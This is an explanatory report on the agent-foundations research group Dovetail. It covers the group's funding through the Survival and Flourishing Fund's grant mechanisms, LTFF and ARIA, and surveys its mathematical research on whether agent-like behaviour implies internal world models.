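# Survival and Flourishing Fund support for Dovetail, Alex Altair's agent-foundations research group

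## What is Dovetail, and how does the Survival and Flourishing Fund pay groups like it?

Dovetail is a small research group, led by Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood, that does mathematical research on agents. An agent here is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes and not others, such as an animal, a person or a capable AI system. The group works in agent foundations, a field that seeks precise definitions of agents, goals, optimization and world models, and theorems about them. A world model is the structure inside an agent that carries information about how its environment behaves. In *About this wiki*, Altair calls the field "both pre-paradigmatic and interdisciplinary". "Pre-paradigmatic" means roughly that its researchers do not yet share a standard set of problems and methods. *Our research agenda* lists helping to form such a paradigm among Dovetail's aims. The Survival and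 Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organizes grant recommendations for the Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn and other funders, is one of Dovetail's reported backers, but SFF does not list the group in its 2024 or 2025 tables, and the grant remains unconfirmed.

Altair came to this work from outside academia. According to his biography in Dovetail's *Contributors*, he dropped out of college twice and has been a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a Californian nonprofit where much of the field began), a scholar in the mentoring programme MATS, and a research lead at AI Safety Camp, where newcomers join a project for a few months. Harwood, who has a physics PhD from University College London, came to agent foundations through the same camp in January 2024. Altair ran his camp project in early 2024 to test whether he should lead other people at all. In September 2024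 he advertised a second trial, a three-month fellowship whose participants were paid with money from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a separate grantmaker. Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) recounts that both groups spent most of their three months getting up to speed, so he extended the fellowship by four months. The name Dovetail, the website and the wiki date from that fellowship. He wanted the group's identity to be built around a research agenda, with himself less visible.

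### From application to Speculation Grant

In its March 2026 FAQ, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a website that organizes materials for donations, not a grantmaking entity. It publishes recommendations, and other bodies pay. The sums have grown quickly. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists totals of $2.01 million for the late 2019 round and $19.86 million for the main 2024 round. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives an expected total of $34.92 million for 2025.

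An applicant submits one rolling application, which counts both as a request for a Speculation Grant and as an entry to the next S-Process round. Speculation Grants are faster because one person with a budget, a "Speculator", can approve them alone. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, there are about 40 Speculators with a combined budget of about $20 million, all of it from Tallinn. A typical budget is $400,000. Approval can come within a week of the request, and charities usually receive the money about 20 business days later, though legal checks can add one to three months. The full S-Process takes six to eight months.

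Speculators never hold the money. Each budget is an entry in a spreadsheet, and it grows or shrinks according to what later evaluators think of the grants. SFF illustrates the mechanism with an imaginary Speculator, Alice, who starts with $200,000 and approves $50,000 for an institute. That leaves her $150,000. In the next round, Tallinn's chosen evaluators state how valuable each dollar to the institute was, on a scale where the most valuable dollar he grants in the round counts as exactly $1. Suppose they rate the $50,000 as worth $33,000 on that scale. Tallinn also sets a total sum for replenishing budgets, and the software divides it in proportion to these ratings:

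settlement value = rated value of the grant × (replenishment budget ÷ rated value of all Speculation Grants)

If the replenishment budget is three times the total rated value, Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 and ends with $249,000, more than she began with. A Speculator who wants a bigger budget therefore has to predict what the evaluators will like. Speculators can instead back things the evaluators will probably undervalue, but they would then have less to spend next time.

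### How Recommenders divide the money

SFF calls its evaluators Recommenders and its grant round the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The 2025 round had twelve Recommenders in three tracks: six in the Main Track, three in the Fairness Track and three in the Freedom Track. The Fairness and Freedom tracks give extra weight to applications about spreading the benefits of AI and about preventing concentrations of authority. Applicants can flag themselves for either, but Recommenders in every track may evaluate every eligible application. Groups that prove theorems and don't work on fairness or freedom can therefore still receive money from those tracks, and some did.

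Each Recommender states, for each applicant, how much value a further dollar would have at different levels of funding, rather than voting yes or no. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was a Recommender in 2021 and 2024, explains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi, 2024) that this lets a Recommender put a very high priority on an applicant's first $100,000 and little or none on anything beyond it. The Recommenders then meet three or four times, for three hours each time, and revise their numbers as they talk.

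Tallinn, as the funder, decides how much money to route through each Recommender. The software then cycles through the Recommenders, each in turn giving $1,000 to the applicant with the highest value by that Recommender's own numbers, given what the applicant has already received. The cycle repeats until the money runs out.

Under this rule, an applicant does best with one or two strong supporters. Lukewarm approval from all twelve Recommenders may bring in nothing, because each runs out of money before reaching the middle of the list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says in its 2025 announcement that the system favours things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. One component, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, does pull the results towards the average. It is a simulated evaluator whose numbers are the equally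 weighted average of the real Recommenders' numbers. It accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, about a tenth.

An applicant's final figure is the sum of its allotments from the three tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), a mathematical research group in roughly the same field as Dovetail, got $140,000: $47,000 from the Main Track, $71,000 from the Freedom Track, nothing from the Fairness Track and $22,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Tallinn can adjust the amounts at the end and make grants that the S-Process did not endorse. In 2024 SFF also set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants on its own initiative, without applications.

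### How the two grants combine

If a group has already received a Speculation Grant of Y and the S-Process recommends Z, the further payment is max(0, Z − Y), so the group's total is the larger of the two amounts. The 2025 table includes cases where the Speculation Grant was larger and cases where the S-Process recommendation was.

| Applicant | Speculation Grant (Y) | S-Process recommendation (Z) | Further payment | Total |
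|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | $50,000 | $140,000 | $90,000 | $140,000 |
| James Payor | $210,000 | $202,000 | $0 | $210,000 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 | $0 | $235,000 |

CORAL was still to receive $90,000. Payor, an individual researcher, had already received slightly more than the Recommenders would have given, and kept it. The gap was much larger for the institute, which the Recommenders valued at little more than a third of what Speculators had already approved. Such excesses totaled $0.59 million across the round.

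Adding the two columns would therefore overstate what a group received. A recommendation can also include a Matching Pledge, which Tallinn pays only if the group first raises outside donations. CORAL and Payor had no Matching Pledge, but MIRI's was $1,392,000 of its $1,607,000 recommendation.

### Receiving charities

SFF will not recommend money to an individual researcher who lacks a fiscal sponsor, and a nonprofit project needs either charitable status of its own or a host that has it. Hence the "Receiving Charity" column in SFF's tables: the legal entity that takes the grant on the project's behalf. CORAL's was Ashgro, Inc., and Payor's was the Good Forever Foundation. Ashgro explains the arrangement to prospective clients. Donor-advised funds and private foundations often require their grants to go to public charities, and setting one up is slow and expensive for a small project. So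 the project legally becomes part of Ashgro, its leader becomes an Ashgro employee, and Ashgro keeps a percentage of the funding, from about 5% upwards. (A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. Most Speculation Grants come out of one that Tallinn's donations fill.)

Altair received the LTFF grant for Dovetail's first fellowship in his personal bank account and reported it to the IRS as income. SFF could not have paid him that way. He would have needed a host charity, a charity of his own or an incorporated company to receive the money. If he had used a host charity, its name would appear beside the project's in any published table.

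SFF has no reporting requirements of its own and leaves any such terms to the entity that pays the grant. It says it generally does not track what grantees do after they receive the money. By default, recipients must release any intellectual property openly.

### What a small Speculation Grant is worth as an endorsement

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) wrote in its announcement of the 2026 round that over 95% of applications *evaluated in past rounds* had received a Speculation Grant. The grants directory Granted AI (2026) misreports this as SFF awarding the grants "automatically to over 95% of applicants". The figure is high almost entirely because of the entry rule. A Speculation Grant guarantees an application a place in the round, and the only other way in is for a Recommender to add it by hand, which SFF calls rare. The figure therefore doesn't show how many applicants Speculators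 turn away. SFF does not publish that number, but it does notify applicants who were turned away once the deadline has passed.

Zvi, who could see the rejected applications, called the grant "a strong quality filter" and credited it with much of the improvement in the 2024 round. He said the threshold that year was $10,000 in Speculation Grants.

That threshold helps explain the small Speculation Grants. Seven entries in the 2025 table show a Speculation Grant of exactly $10,000, and their eventual recommendations run from $28,000 to $336,000. A Speculator probably gave each $10,000 grant so that the Recommenders would consider the application. (The table leaves out applicants who were considered but recommended nothing, so the real spread is probably wider.) The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, which covers the programme's launch in 2022, cautions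 that individuals select these grants, "instead of a committee that reflects the values of the fund at large". A small Speculation Grant is therefore evidence that at least one well-connected person thought the project deserved consideration. An S-Process recommendation is better evidence, since it follows discussion and competition with about a hundred other applicants.

### Complaints about the process

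Oliver Habryka helped build the S-Process and is also an outspoken critic of it. In a conversation that Austin Chen of the charitable funding platform Manifund published in 2026, Habryka called the application "extremely difficult and confusing" and said he had been trying to fix it for years. He said applicants have to give answers in three forms and can lose the grant by forgetting one item. They must also explain why they need money quickly, even when they don't, because only a Speculation Grant guarantees them a place in the main round. Chen, who had applied to SFF, said it was the most complicated application he had ever seen, but he liked that SFF's grants come without restrictions and that Speculation Grants arrive fairly fast.

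Habryka also complained that SFF had blocked Speculation Grants to advocacy organizations midway through the 2026 round. He estimated that about 25 organizations were affected and guessed that between $3 million and $10 million was held up. Such a ban would not apply to a mathematics group, but it shows that SFF's managers can overrule the Speculators.

Habryka was not a neutral witness, because he was planning a competing platform at the time and looking for funders to join it. Still, Chen's complaints as an applicant match his, and Chen also granted that SFF "produces pretty good allocations year after year". Nobody identifiable as SFF staff replied in the comments under the conversation. Habryka objected that SFF wants every Recommender to read every application, but SFF's 2026 instructions ask them only to skim each application that has a Speculation Grant.

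Skimming applications also has a drawback, which probably affects groups like Dovetail most. In 2024 Zvi had well over 100 applications to judge and read most of them once. He was most confident when someone he trusted vouched for a project or when he could verify excellent work himself, and he admitted that this favours insiders. Abstract mathematics whose benefits are distant is hard to verify in an hour. He wrote that it is hard to get people to back "a bunch of abstract math on the chance it is world changing". He kept agent foundations on his own list in 2024 because he was unsure how soon advanced AI would arrive and thought the expected value of more funding there was still very large. But he gave it less emphasis than he had three years earlier.

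## Did the Survival and Flourishing Fund give money to Dovetail, and who else did?

In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended grants of $19,000 and $1,000,000, from Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, for a project called Dovetail, which is very probably Altair and Harwood's group. The recommendation doesn't prove that the money was paid, and SFF's lists for earlier years contain no grant to Dovetail or to Altair by name. Two other institutions have funded the group. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Altair $60,000 in 2024, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, supports Dovetail through a scheme that pays up to £500,000 per project.

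### The 2026 recommendation

SFF doesn't say which of the two funders gives which amount, but the amounts almost certainly follow the order of the names. Matching Pledges appear in many rows where Tallinn is the only funder, and where he shares a row with Moskovitz, any pledge is always attached to the first amount. Tallinn's part of the Dovetail grant would then be $19,000, less than 2% of the total. Moskovitz would be giving the rest, even though people describe SFF as Tallinn's fund.

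Tallinn's share was also small for some other groups, so it probably doesn't reflect particular doubts about Dovetail. In the same list, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, has $9,000 from Tallinn and $306,000 from Moskovitz, and the biosecurity group SecureBio has $31,000 and $896,000. Tallinn was the only funder in 2025. In 2026 Moskovitz's amounts add up to about $29 million across 70 entries, which is much of the reason the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects the main round to distribute $63.64 million, compared with its earlier estimate of $14 million to $28 million.

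Dovetail's $1,000,000 is the seventh largest of Moskovitz's 70 amounts and the only one that is an exact multiple of $100,000. The software doesn't usually produce round figures, so perhaps a person set this one, for example when the funders made their final adjustments. This is a guess, because the list doesn't show how any amount was decided.

The Dovetail in SFF's entry is probably Altair's group, but the evidence is circumstantial. The entry names neither Altair nor Harwood, and unrelated organizations use the same name, including a software company. The match is supported by existing reports that SFF funds Altair's group, and by the choice of receiving charity, Anti Entropy, which has no other entry in SFF's lists from late 2021 onwards. According to *Announcing SparkWell*, the SparkWell programme, which is linked to Anti Entropy, provides fiscal sponsorship and related services for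 a 7% fee. This would suit Altair, who said in 2025 that he wanted to turn Dovetail into a proper organization and would apply for more grants, since a host charity is one way to take SFF's money. If the 7% fee applied to the whole sum, the host would keep about $71,000.

The host charity could also change. SFF has listed the 2026 money for another project, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), under both the Beacon Institute for Global Catastrophic Risk and Principles of Intelligence. SFF warned in its 2025 announcement that such details might change, and that some recommendations might never become grants if Tallinn found them too difficult or slow to finalize.

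A statement from Dovetail or Anti Entropy that the money had arrived would confirm both the recipient's identity and the payment. A financial report from the paying fund would be nearly as good, although it might list only Anti Entropy. A funder's logo on Dovetail's website would confirm the funding relationship but not the amount.

Dovetail probably received a Speculation Grant, because few applications enter a round without one. The 2026 list doesn't show these grants separately, but any such grant would normally count towards the $1,019,000.

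### SFF's earlier lists

Neither Dovetail nor Altair appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) or in the 2025 table. SFF's combined list also has no entry under either name for any round from the second half of 2021 to 2025. The name Dovetail only dates from the first fellowship, so Altair's is the relevant name for most of that period.

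The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page lists 28 grants, all from 2024, and none went to Dovetail or Altair. Most were much larger than any sum Altair had handled by then, and the largest was $4 million to the Canadian AI institute Mila.

After its 2024 and 2025 rounds, SFF published suggestions for other donors, based on simulations of what its Recommenders would do with more money. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024) covers an additional $5 million or $10 million, and *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) covers an additional $5 million or $15 million. Neither lists Anti Entropy as a receiving charity. A listing would have indicated that the Recommenders liked an application, but it would not have been a grant.

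SFF could still have given the group a small grant before 2026. A project that received $10,000 from a Speculator and then nothing from the Recommenders would not appear in the round's table or in the published totals. Seven organizations in the 2025 table account for all of that year's excess Speculation Grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a separate list of Speculation Grants, but it is badly out of date. The fund still describes about 20 grantors there with a combined budget of about $4 million, a fifth of the later figure, and the list's 24 entries don't include CORAL's $50,000 from 2025. Altair's absence from the list is therefore almost no evidence about whether he received a Speculation Grant in 2024 or 2025.

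A grant to a Dovetail member might also be listed under an unexpected name, because SFF lists some projects under a researcher's name and others under a programme or laboratory. There is no evidence of such a grant. Dovetail may not have applied before 2026, or it may have applied and been rejected, since SFF doesn't publish the names of unsuccessful applicants.

### What SFF recommended for similar work

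SFF was funding agent foundations before Dovetail appeared in its lists. The table compares Dovetail with the recipients closest to it in subject, several of which are individuals or very small teams. John Wentworth and David Lorell work on "natural latents", a theory of which summaries of the world different observers should converge on. Dovetail (2025) offered one of their open problems to prospective fellows as a possible project. MIRI hosts the Eisenstat Research Program.

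| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 | Recommended in 2026 (Tallinn + Moskovitz) |
|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | none | $19,000 + $1,000,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $65,000 + $435,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | none under this name |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | none under this name |
| James Payor | $202,000 | $9,000 + $198,000 |
| AFFINE, Technical Research | $165,000 | $37,000 + $166,000 |
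| CORAL | $140,000 | none under this name |
| AFFINE, Algorithm Design | $79,000 | none under this name |

SFF's tables don't list who ran the two AFFINE projects or connect either one with Altair or Harwood. The subject the projects share with Dovetail is not a reason to count AFFINE's money as Dovetail's.

The seven 2025 recommendations total $1,667,000. Dovetail's 2026 figure is about three fifths of that and exceeds the combined 2026 figures for Eisenstat, Payor and AFFINE ($910,000), which is striking for a newcomer whose first fellowship ran on $60,000. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because Payor's money supports research led by one person, while Dovetail recruits and pays several. Altair had also said he wanted enough to hire people full-time for at least a year, and SFF doesn't say how many years each grant should cover.

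Of the $1,667,000 in 2025, the Freedom Track's three Recommenders supplied $691,000, slightly more than the $634,000 from the Main Track's six. The Synthetic Mean Recommender supplied the other $342,000, and the Fairness Track supplied nothing. With so few Recommenders, one or two people could greatly raise or lower these totals. Eisenstat's recommendation rose from $103,000 in 2024, all of it from the Freedom Track, to $593,000 in 2025. Dovetail's absence in 2025 and its million dollars in 2026 could likewise reflect a change of Recommenders or funders as much as a change in the group's work.

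### The other funders

| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | 2024 | $60,000 | Paying people to do research with Altair | Strong: Altair published the amount |
| ARIA | 2025, perhaps again in 2026 | Unconfirmed; up to £500,000 | Mathematical research and fellows' pay | Strong for the grant, weak for the amount |
| Patreon donors | From 2025 | Unknown | More researcher hours | Altair announced the page, but no total is confirmed |
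| Moskovitz, through SFF | 2026 | $1,000,000 | General support | Strong for a recommendation to "Dovetail"; payment unconfirmed |
| Tallinn, through SFF | 2026 | $19,000 | General support | Same as for Moskovitz |

#### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF money came first. In *Work with me on agent foundations*, the advertisement for the 2024 fellowship, Altair described it as a grant "to fund someone to do research with me". He ended up with four fellows. LTFF had told him he could take the entire sum as his own salary, but he spent much of it on the fellows. He had already been paying one of them with his own money between applying for the grant and receiving it, and he came to regard that as part of the same project.

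LTFF has since begun to close. EA Funds, which ran it, announced in 2026 that a new Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team would take over most of the areas LTFF funded. LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million and averaging about $43,000 each, so Altair's was somewhat larger than usual. The new fund will accept individuals as well as organizations, and its grants will typically be below $150,000, so a researcher in Altair's 2024 position could still apply. But the fund is starting with about $1 million, roughly what SFF's two funders may give Dovetail alone, and it expects grants above $300,000 to be rare.

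#### ARIA

ARIA lists Dovetail Research, under Harwood's name, as one of 15 active "opportunity seeds" in *Mathematics for Safe AI*. Seeds are smaller projects outside ARIA's main programmes, so Dovetail is not part of the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in the same research area. CORAL also has a seed, so ARIA and SFF have both backed this kind of mathematics.

The size of Dovetail's award is unconfirmed, and the £500,000 figure is only the scheme's ceiling. The group's hiring plans for the money give a rough sense of scale. In its 2025 advertisement, Dovetail sought roughly four to six people at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year. Five people working full-time for a year would cost £180,000 in pay, before pay for Altair and Harwood or other costs. Most places were initially for only 10 weeks, so the actual cost of fellows could have been much lower.

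It is also unclear whether ARIA has funded Dovetail once or twice. The 2025 advertisement, which closed on 15 September, mentioned a recent ARIA grant to fund more team members "over the next year". In its next advertisement, Dovetail (2026) again said it had "recently received an ARIA grant", and on 22 April the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) posted a notice describing recent ARIA funding for theoretical research in AI safety. These later mentions suggest a second grant, but ARIA lists only one Dovetail project. The two advertisements are worded almost identically, so Dovetail may have reused the old text, and the original year of funding could still have covered fellows starting in spring 2026.

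The 2025 advertisement said the group was "especially looking for people based in the UK", but the 2026 one required applicants to live and be eligible to work there because of funding conditions. The change could reflect a new agreement or a stricter reading of the old one. Until ARIA or Dovetail identifies a second award, it is safer to count only one. The residence rule is also one reason a general support grant through SFF would be useful to the group even with ARIA's backing. Altair lives in the San Francisco Bay Area, and general support could pay for researchers outside Britain.

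#### Patreon

Altair opened the Patreon page in 2025 and asked people who earned their living from AI safety grants not to donate, because some of the money would be lost to taxes and fees. Small Patreon donations could pay for some hours of research, but they are unlikely to have changed what the group could do.

### Why SFF's money for other funds doesn't count

Someone could reasonably have called SFF a backer of Dovetail before 2026 because SFF recommended money to LTFF, which then paid Altair. SFF recommended $675,000 and $1,417,000 in the two rounds of 2021, and $692,000 in the second round of 2023. Together, these sums equal about 8% of everything LTFF has granted. By a crude proportional estimate, about $4,800 of Altair's $60,000 would be SFF money.

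But SFF's evaluators had judged LTFF as a grantmaker, not Altair's plan, which LTFF's own managers decided to fund. Once the money was in LTFF's general budget, nobody could say which donor had paid for which grant. SFF also recommended $130,000 in 2021 for AI Safety Camp, where Altair ran his first group project, so counting indirect support would mean treating that as funding for Dovetail too.

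The same goes for Manifund, for which SFF recommended $90,000 in 2024. No Manifund grant to Dovetail is confirmed, and any such grant would have been the decision of Manifund's donors or regrantors (people it gives budgets to make grants).

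## What does Dovetail study, and why might it matter for AI safety?

Dovetail's central question, which it calls the agent structure problem, is whether a system that reliably acts like an agent must also be built like one. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* conjectures that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. For example, a system that outside observers see reaching good outcomes in many different environments would probably contain a world model and some procedure for choosing actions that serve a goal. Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about the idea in 2019, and John Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it. The field has not yet agreed on a precise statement of the conjecture.

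Developers train AI systems until they perform well, so they know much more about the systems' behaviour than about their structure. If the conjecture is true, strong performance across many environments would be evidence that a system is an agent, which many safety researchers consider the most dangerous kind of AI. If it is false, some systems could perform just as reliably without being agents. Dovetail argues that these would be less dangerous, and that knowing how to build them would make safety easier to achieve. A non-agent that behaved exactly like an agent in every situation would do the same harm. But structure still matters because nobody can test every situation, and a system's structure may help predict what it will do in new ones.

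### Why a lookup table is not enough

The usual counterexample is a lookup table, which lists every possible input and the action to take for each. It could copy any agent's behaviour without containing a goal or doing any planning. But the table would be enormous. If a system receives one yes-or-no signal at each step, and the right action can depend on every signal so far, then after t steps the table needs a separate row for each of 2^t possible histories.

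| Signals received | Rows needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 |

A table listing an action for every combination of 300 yes-or-no signals would need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80), even though the signals hold only about as much data as a short sentence of text. A program that computes each action when needed might be only a few lines long.

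So the conjecture can't hold for every imaginable system, but it might hold for systems small enough to fit in a computer. The difficult cases are in between. For instance, a size argument alone doesn't rule out the possibility that a neural network is a large collection of rules of thumb.

A selection theorem is a result of the form "any system selected for behaviour X must have internal property Y". Dovetail mostly studies the case where Y is a world model. That term has no settled meaning. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

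### The Good Regulator Theorem

A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances in order to control an outcome, as a thermostat does. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* (1970), Conant and Ashby claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated", meaning the two have the same structure.

In their setup, a system is in a random state S, the regulator makes a response R, and the two together fix an outcome Z. The regulator sees S perfectly. It succeeds to the extent that it lowers the Shannon entropy of Z, which measures how spread out the outcomes are:

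H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z))

Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain. Simplicity means that the regulator doesn't randomize when it gains nothing by doing so.

Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, with a probability of 1/3 each. On mild and hot days the regulator always does whatever makes the room comfortable. On cold days it tosses a coin: heads, it turns on the heating and the room is comfortable; tails, it does nothing and the room is chilly. The room is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and chilly with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always heats on cold days, the room is always comfortable and the entropy falls to zero. (The probabilities come from an example in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a post from Dovetail's first fellowship.)

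The general proof works the same way. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same system state, it can lower the entropy by always producing whichever outcome is already more common overall. The simplicity condition then rules out choosing randomly between responses that lead to the same outcome. The best regulator's response is therefore a deterministic function of the system's state.

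The theorem proves only that, which is much weaker than having a model, because a function can ignore its input. In a building so well insulated that the room is comfortable in any weather, the best regulator does nothing every day. Its response satisfies the theorem but contains no information about the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reject the theorem as evidence of a model for this reason. Low entropy also isn't the same as success, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F achieves it.

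Several people have tried to repair the theorem. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) added an information bottleneck. A regulator that must compress what it has learned into limited memory, for use in many possible later tasks, does have to build a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, another post from the fellowship, drops the assumption that the regulator sees the system perfectly. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model, though that model may be trivial.

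### The Internal Model Principle

The Internal Model Principle comes closer to requiring a real model. In its usual plain statement, a regulator working from feedback has to contain "a dynamic model of its environment". Dovetail's *Our Writings* gives this version but warns that every word of it needs a footnote.

The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the standard version for linear systems in the 1970s. It assumes that the disturbance follows fixed dynamics of its own, such as staying constant or oscillating at a set frequency, and that the controller works from the error, the gap between the actual and desired values. If the error shrinks to zero over time, and still does so when the properties of the controlled system change slightly, then the controller must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

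Suppose a room loses heat at a constant but unknown rate. A heater whose output is proportional to the error can't hold the target temperature, because at zero error it produces no heat and the room cools. A heater whose output depends on the running total of its past errors can hold it. Once the error reaches zero, the total stops changing, and the heater keeps producing just enough heat to replace what escapes. The running total is the internal model because it stays constant when the error is zero, just as the heat loss does. An oscillating disturbance would require an internal oscillator of the same frequency.

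This conclusion is about what is inside the controller, as the agent structure problem requires. But the model covers only the disturbance, and the heater doesn't use it to compare possible actions, so few people would call the heater an agent.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result about more capable systems. Their environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions and doesn't randomize. It can accept different goals, each of which is a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at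 least (1 − δ) times the best possible, so δ measures how far it may fall short.

An experimenter can work out the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. Imagine a robot with a lever that opens a hatch with probability 0.3, a figure the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter gives the robot an either-or goal: go left first and then have the hatch open at most k times in 100 pulls, or go right first and have it open more than k times. The robot's first move shows which alternative it is pursuing, and a competent robot pursues the likelier one. When k is 10 it goes right, and when k is 50 it goes left. The switch comes near k = 30, so the experimenter estimates the probability as 30/100. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives a complete model of the environment. The error in each estimate satisfies

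|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with 100 pulls has depth 201, because each pull involves two subgoals (pull the lever, get the required result) and the first move adds one more. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.048 for 100 pulls and about 0.015 for 1,000. An agent that can handle deep enough goals must therefore encode an accurate model even if it often fails, though the model may be poor for rare transitions. This does not apply to agents that care only about the next step, because Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices can reveal nothing about the probabilities.

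They also tested the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method's average error was still low and shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Still, this doesn't solve the agent structure problem. The theorem shows that the agent's policy, the full rule that maps goals and histories to actions, contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the agent uses that information to plan. It also applies to any architecture, so a huge lookup table that performed well enough would count as containing a world model.

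### The problems Dovetail advertised

In its 2025 fellowship advertisement, Dovetail suggested several problems to applicants. One was to extend a theorem about entropy to several time steps, or to replace entropy with utility. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, had limited how much a controller can reduce the entropy of its environment in one step:

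ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A)

Here ΔH is the reduction in entropy, and ΔH_blind is the largest reduction any policy could achieve from any initial distribution of states without seeing the environment. I(X;A) is the mutual information between the initial state X and the action A, or how many bits the action reveals about the state.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates the theorem with a game. A computer picks a random string of five bits, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise it outputs its own string. The player wants to make the output as predictable as possible. A player who sees none of the computer's bits can reduce the output's entropy only from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees one bit first can reduce it to 4.85, and one who sees all five can reduce it to zero.

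ΔH_blind for this game is 1 bit. A blind player does best when the computer chooses with equal probability between 00000 and one other string, because entering that other string makes the output certain. A player who removes all 5 bits of entropy must therefore have at least 4 bits of information about the computer's string. Having that information doesn't guarantee removing the entropy, since a player could see the whole string and always enter its exact opposite.

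Part of the utility version already existed. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the result to convex cost functions. In 2026, a Dovetail fellow proved a related one-step bound for agents that steer towards a chosen distribution of outcomes.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) has the closest result for several time steps. Its agent maximizes reward over time in an environment with n states and m actions (n no longer means depth). A policy assigns one action to each state, so there are m^n policies. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, almost every environment has exactly one best policy, and each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments by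 a factor of m^n, which amounts to n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Fully describing the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so an agent can be perfect at one task while its policy contains only a little information about its world. The result requires an exactly optimal policy with no memory and no randomness. It also concerns information about how the environment works, whereas Touchette and Lloyd measured information about its current state. Harwood and colleagues list near-optimal policies as future work, and the multi-step version of the original entropy bound still appears to be open.

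Dovetail also asked for a more plausible set of goals that would give the same result as Richens and colleagues' theorem. An either-or goal about 100 lever pulls is short in English but huge in the theorem's formal language, which requires a list of every acceptable sequence of results. There are about 3 × 10^25 ways for the hatch to open exactly 30 times. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) needs goals with only two sequences each. The robot might choose between the hatch opening on the next pull and the hatch staying shut on each of the next s pulls. If the hatch opens with probability 0.3, the robot prefers the second option when s = 3 (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) and the first when s = 4 (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Those two choices show that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32. With longer sequences, the error shrinks in proportion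 to log n/n, faster than in the original theorem.

Cifuentes also extended the original theorem to agents that randomize, provided δ is below 1/2, and to agents that can't fully see their environment. He points out that the second extension is odd, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, and the agent can achieve them by moving mostly at random. The result would not always hold for goals about what the agent observes, and it might also fail if slowness were penalized. Cifuentes has made the goals much simpler, but he has only partly met the request for plausible ones, since it's hard to see why anyone would want a hatch to stay shut exactly three times in a row.

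The third problem concerns natural latents, a kind of shared summary that Wentworth and David Lorell study. Take two long series of flips of the same biased coin. The coin's bias is a natural latent because you can estimate it well from either series alone, and once you know it, knowing one series doesn't help you predict the other. According to *Natural Latents* (2025), two agents that make the same predictions are guaranteed to be able to translate a concept between them if it is a natural latent. This could matter for safety because people need to know whether an AI system's concepts correspond to their own.

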